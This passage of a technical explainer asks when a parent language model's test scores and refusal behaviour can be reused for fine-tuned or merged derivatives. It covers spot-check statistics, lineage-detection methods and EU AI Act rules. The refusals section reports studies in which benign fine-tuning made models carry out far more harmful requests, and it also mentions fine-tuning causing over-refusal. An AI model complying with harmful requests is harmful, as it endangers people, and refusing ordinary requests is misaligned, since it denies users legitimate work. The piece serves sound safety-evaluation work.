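| Light LoRA at a low learning rate | Spot check | Spot check | Spot check | Re-run |
| SFT on facts with short answers | Spot check | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run* |
| Continued pretraining | Re-run, by subject | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run* |
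| Reasoning training | Spot check* | Re-run | Re-run* | Re-run* |
| Merge of close relatives | Spot check | Re-run | Re-run* | Re-run |

Knowledge scores carry over best, but skipping the spot check would still be risky. Qwen3-4B lost almost 20 points on MMLU when Prashant and colleagues trained it on facts about invented authors at a high learning rate. After continued pretraining, a model needs a full test with separate results for each subject, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost more than a quarter of its parent's knowledge of history, law and similar subjects. The 15 merges that Heyrani Nobari and colleagues made all stayed within 1.5 points of the nearer parent on MMLU, though they came from only three parents.

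A developer can use a parent's likelihood score only to estimate the child's likelihood score. If users will read the child's written answers, the developer needs a test that scores written answers, and those scores are much less stable.

The first row applies only to light training. When Prashant and colleagues chose LoRA settings to maximize learning, Qwen3-4B still lost 9 points on IFEval. If a model card mentions LoRA but doesn't give the learning rate or amount of data, the second row is the safer guide.

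Some of a parent's scores are no guide to its derivatives' scores. A base model has little assistant behaviour to pass on, so its IFEval score is irrelevant to an assistant trained from it. A parent's mathematics score is usually far below that of a derivative trained for reasoning.

A parent's result can also be reused only if the child is tested under the same conditions. Padmanabhan and colleagues' IFEval score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 33 points higher than Lyu and colleagues', so a developer who compared a child's new score with the wrong one could see a large change that training didn't cause. The developer can avoid this by rerunning the parent on the spot-check questions with the prompts and marking program used for the child.

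### How many questions a spot check needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a real fall of size δ four times out of five, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of questions needed is about

n = 7.84 × V / δ².

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance of detection. V is the variance each question contributes to the comparison, and it depends on the design.

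- If parent and child answer different random questions, V is p(1 − p) for the parent plus the same for the child, where p is the share of right answers.
- If the developer already knows the parent's exact score on the whole test, V contains only the child's part.
- If both models answer the same questions, V is the share of questions whose mark changes, minus δ².

The table applies the formula to a parent that scores 70%.

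| Design | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 1,372 for each model | 159 for each model |
| Child's sample against the parent's exact score | 713 | 86 |
| Same questions, with 5% newly right | 463 | 79 |
| Same questions, with 1% newly right | 212 | 51 |

Using the same questions for both models helps because an unusually easy or hard sample shifts both scores together and barely changes the difference between them. Only the questions on which the models differ add noise, so the reduction in questions needed is greatest when the child has changed little. About 80 questions are enough to detect a 15-point fall with almost any design that includes the parent's exact score or its answers.

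A 5-point fall is much harder to detect. If an average of 10 out of 100 shared questions go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right, the test would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time. Even a 10-point fall can be ambiguous with 100 questions. A child that loses 18 right answers and gains 8 has such a fall, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if losses and gains were equally likely.

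A spot check can miss a real fall in score. If the parent and derivative get the same total score on 463 shared questions, but their marks differ on 15% of them, the true change could still be up to about 3.5 points in either direction. The developer should therefore report that range instead of writing "unchanged".

Running more tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Seven independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one about 30% of the time even if the child were exactly as capable as its parent. Repeating any failed test on new questions can filter these out with little extra testing.

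### Choosing more informative questions

Some questions reveal more than others. Item response theory, which exam designers developed for people, gives each question i a difficulty bᵢ and a discrimination aᵢ, and gives each model an ability θ. The probability of a right answer is

P = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The information that one question provides about θ is aᵢ² × P × (1 − P). If two questions discriminate equally well, one that the model gets right half the time provides about five times as much information as one it gets right 95% of the time.

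In 2024, Maia Polo and colleagues used this idea to build tinyBenchmarks, grouping questions that models tend to get right or wrong together and keeping a representative of each group. With a hundred of these questions, they could estimate a model's score on the full MMLU, which has about 14,000, to within about two points on average. Kipnis and colleagues then built metabench from the results of more than 5,000 models on six tests. They kept under 3% of the questions and could still reconstruct the score on each test with a typical error of one to two points.

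Careful selection may matter less than these results suggest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than a simple alternative that draws questions at random and uses regression on earlier models' results to predict results on the rest. All the methods worked best for models similar to earlier ones, and their advantage shrank sharply when the new model was more accurate than any earlier model.

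A lightly fine-tuned child closely resembles the earlier models that the method relies on, so its predicted score should be fairly accurate. But if training has taught the child to answer in one sentence, or to leave out the final letter that the marking program looks for, it will fail questions of every difficulty. Few earlier models showed that pattern, so the predicted score could be badly wrong. A random sample of questions gives a fair estimate in both cases, so it is better for finding damage, while selected questions suit the routine ranking of many similar models.

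With either kind of sample, the developer should also read a few dozen of the answers to catch faults of format.

### When nobody recorded the parent

All of this assumes that the parent is known, as do lineage averaging and matrix factorisation, but on public sites this information is often missing or wrong. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) examined a dataset of 1.2 million models crawled from Hugging Face. One of the dataset's tasks is to identify the model from which another derives. Reading the derived model's card did nearly as well as the best method that learned from the network of links.

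The same audit found that looking up a parent's records automatically can return the wrong records. In three of the four files that describe models and their relations, the identification numbers did not match those in the main dataset, so programs that joined the files by number attached facts, including lineage, to the wrong items. Every file passed the usual checks for valid numbers, but comparing names exposed the error within seconds.

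If the card is silent, a developer can compare what the models write. PhyloLM, by Yax and colleagues, borrows a measure of relatedness from population genetics. The beginning of a text plays the part of a gene, and each possible continuation is a variant of that gene. For two models with continuation probabilities P₁ and P₂, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) × P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

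summed over all beginnings g and continuations a. Suppose there is only one beginning, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the second does so 60% and 40% of the time. The similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94. Two models that never choose the same continuation would have a similarity of 0.

The method takes 128 passage openings from mathematical text or program code and samples 32 continuations of each. That makes 4,096 short queries per model, which use about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the method compares only the first four characters of each continuation. It correctly reconstructed the known family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B.

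Yax and colleagues also used these similarities to predict scores on six tests. To check that the method was not just recognising a family, they fitted it on all families but one and predicted the scores of the family left out. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real scores, and 0.64 within single families. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for about half of the variance in scores. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error would be about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 5-point fall and barely small enough to detect a 15-point one.

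The six tests were MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K, so the results don't cover instruction following or refusals. Four characters are also too few to check whether an answer has the right length or format.

*LLM DNA*, submitted to ICLR 2026, compares whole responses instead. Each model answers 600 questions, 100 from each of six public datasets. Another model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The method joins these vectors and multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix to get a much shorter vector, the model's "DNA". Adding a model to the collection does not change the DNA of the others, and the method works for models available only through a paid service.

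The definition requires distances between DNA vectors to track differences in behaviour. If d is the difference in behaviour between two models and τ₁ and τ₂ are their DNA vectors, then for some constants c₁ and c₂,

c₁ × d ≤ ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖ ≤ c₂ × d.

The paper proves that such vectors exist for any finite set of models, and that a random matrix almost always produces them. It also derives a property it calls inheritance, which means that a fine-tuned model has DNA similar to its parent's. This follows only if fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour only slightly, and a developer needs to find out whether it did. The theorem guarantees that a large change in overall behaviour would show up in the DNA, but not that a child stays close to its parent.

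DNA could therefore be a useful alarm. If a child gives one-sentence answers, its DNA would probably differ from its parent's, and the developer would know to run more tests. But the 600 questions come from tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge. A child that answers them all as before but no longer refuses to explain how to make a weapon would look unchanged.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

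Models learn to refuse harmful requests late, during post-training, so the reversion pattern suggests that refusal is fragile too. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, using training data that contained no harmful material. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on four tasks, three times each. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with the original, choosing the proportions by task performance alone.

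The table shows the score on each task and the percentage of 330 harmful requests that the model carried out, according to an automatic classifier. The original model carried out 1.22%.

| Training data | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Harmful requests carried out: fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.80% | 6.38% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.85% | 4.06% |
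| Programming | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Calls to software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.45% | 2.44% |

After medical training, the model carried out about 128 harmful requests, up from about 4. The doctor-patient conversations it was trained on may have taught it to answer whatever it was asked, since doctors rarely refuse to answer patients' questions. Its medical score improved, so that score alone would not have revealed the increased compliance with harmful requests.

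The damage also depended on the parent, and nobody could have predicted how from a description of the training. The same medical data raised the rate from 5.85% to 9.79% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative, and from 3.04% to 7.03% in the small Gemma-2B. The table of recommendations therefore calls for a new refusal test even after light LoRA.

Averaging kept the gain on every task and removed much of the damage, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it never returned the share of requests carried out to the original model's level. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averaged model carried out only 1.92% of the requests, fewer than the original model did.

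Farn and colleagues conclude that plain averaging works better than SLERP, which left the medical rate at 24.27%. The gap is puzzling because the two methods should give almost the same weights for models this closely related. Different mixing proportions or software seem more likely causes than the method itself. Anyone relying on a merge to restore refusals should test the merged model rather than assume that a particular method worked.

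These experiments used models with 2 and 8 billion weights, and the classifier makes mistakes on complex requests. More recent work shows that merging does not always restore safety. It restored refusals here because one parent was the original assistant, which made up a large share of the merge. Kozodoi and colleagues' averages of five specialists and Yang and colleagues' average of a safety specialist and a reasoning model had no such parent and did badly on safety.

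A refusal test should include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, because fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too often, as it may have done with Thede and colleagues' Gemma models. A test with only dangerous requests would miss this change or show it as an improvement. Someone also needs to read the responses, since gibberish would be scored as harmless.

A small rise in a child's failure rate takes far more prompts to detect than a large one. If a child carried out 39% of harmful requests, 20 prompts would almost certainly reveal it, since the chance of seeing no failure would be about 1 in 19,000. Detecting the rise from 1.22% to 3.45% after training on software tools would take about 700 prompts for each model if the two were tested on different prompts. Even if a child refuses all of 100 harmful prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

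### When European rules treat a derivative as a new model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification. However, if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the full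 set of safety duties applies.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The rules for models therefore don't require a small developer to repeat the parent's tests, but they don't establish that the parent's results are valid for the child either. A company that builds the child into a product may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems.

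The threshold does not apply to a developer who modifies its own model. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so for a child with the same number of weights as its parent, the share of compute is about the same as the share of tokens. Qwen2.5-7B was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, so an outside developer would need to use more than 6 trillion to exceed the threshold. The table compares four changes with that figure, assuming 500 tokens per news passage.

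| Change to a Qwen model | Extra tokens | Share of the parent's compute | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 5.5 trillion | 31% | MMLU fell by 6 points |
| Training on mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | Over 1 trillion | About 6% | Lost over a quarter of its knowledge of history, law and similar subjects |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 news passages | About 2.5 million | 0.00001% | IFEval fell by 15 points and MATH by 25 |
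| Averaging five specialists | None | 0% | Refused only 7% to 26% of harmful requests |

Alibaba made the Coder and Math models itself, so the threshold would not apply to them. If an outsider had done the same training, neither would have counted as a new model. Merging requires no training, and a criterion that refers to "the original model" is hard to apply to a merged model with several parents.

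If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for ordinary general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B would reach that threshold after about 730 billion tokens of further training, an eighth of the amount that applies when the original's compute is known. Two developers could therefore do the same training and only one of them become a provider, depending on what each could find out about the parent.

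The Commission chose a relative compute threshold to treat small and large models equally. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking because few modifications meet it today. Compute is also easy to check before training begins, whereas a rule based on behaviour would require every hobbyist to run a set of tests. Much of the damage in the table is outside this law's purpose, because a model that forgets some history or ignores a word limit is worse but not more dangerous.

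The effect of fine-tuning on refusals, however, is hard to predict. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. Farn and colleagues' results make that doubtful, since fine-tuning on the same small medical dataset raised harmful compliance by 4 points in one Llama model and by 38 in its predecessor. Both models are far below the systemic-risk threshold, so these results are evidence of unpredictability, not of systemic risk.

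The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. The review probably concerns the 10²⁵ figure in the Act, because the one-third criterion is in the guidelines and the Commission can change it without legislation.

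### Relying on a similar model's evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of systemic-risk models, comes closest to a rule on reusing test results. It defines a similar model as one the developer assumes to have materially similar capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the tools and access it has). If a new model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer, the developer does not have to publish a summary of its safety report.

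Such a model can also be exempt from independent external evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer has to show that the model performs comparably on benchmarks and is similar in other characteristics, such as architecture. The article notes that developers typically have this information only about their own models.

Comparing architectures doesn't help show whether a parent's test results apply to its fine-tuned child, because the two architectures always match. Comparing benchmark scores is more useful, but Farn and colleagues' medical model would have passed any comparison of medical ability while carrying out 32 times as many harmful requests. The code's definition also includes propensities, which helps prevent this mistake if the developer measures them in the child. Under the definition, such comparisons refer to a single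 version of a model, so a result for the original assistant does not automatically cover a version fine-tuned from it.

The code, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also exempts developers from repeating parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, developers run lighter, often automated evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new stage of development. This resembles a spot check followed by a full test if something looks wrong. Full evaluations must meet a higher standard, which can include adequate sample sizes, statistical power and close inspection of the model's outputs.

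Few derivatives will come under these provisions. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, while the models in most studies of inheritance come from thousands of smaller developers.

Developers' policies have used other triggers for retesting. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure the effect of those improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered updates and distilled models whose capabilities rose unexpectedly. It also covered deployment changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, that made an earlier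 report on the model's safeguards inapplicable. This last condition is the most relevant to refusals, because fine-tuning can remove a safeguard without making the model more capable.
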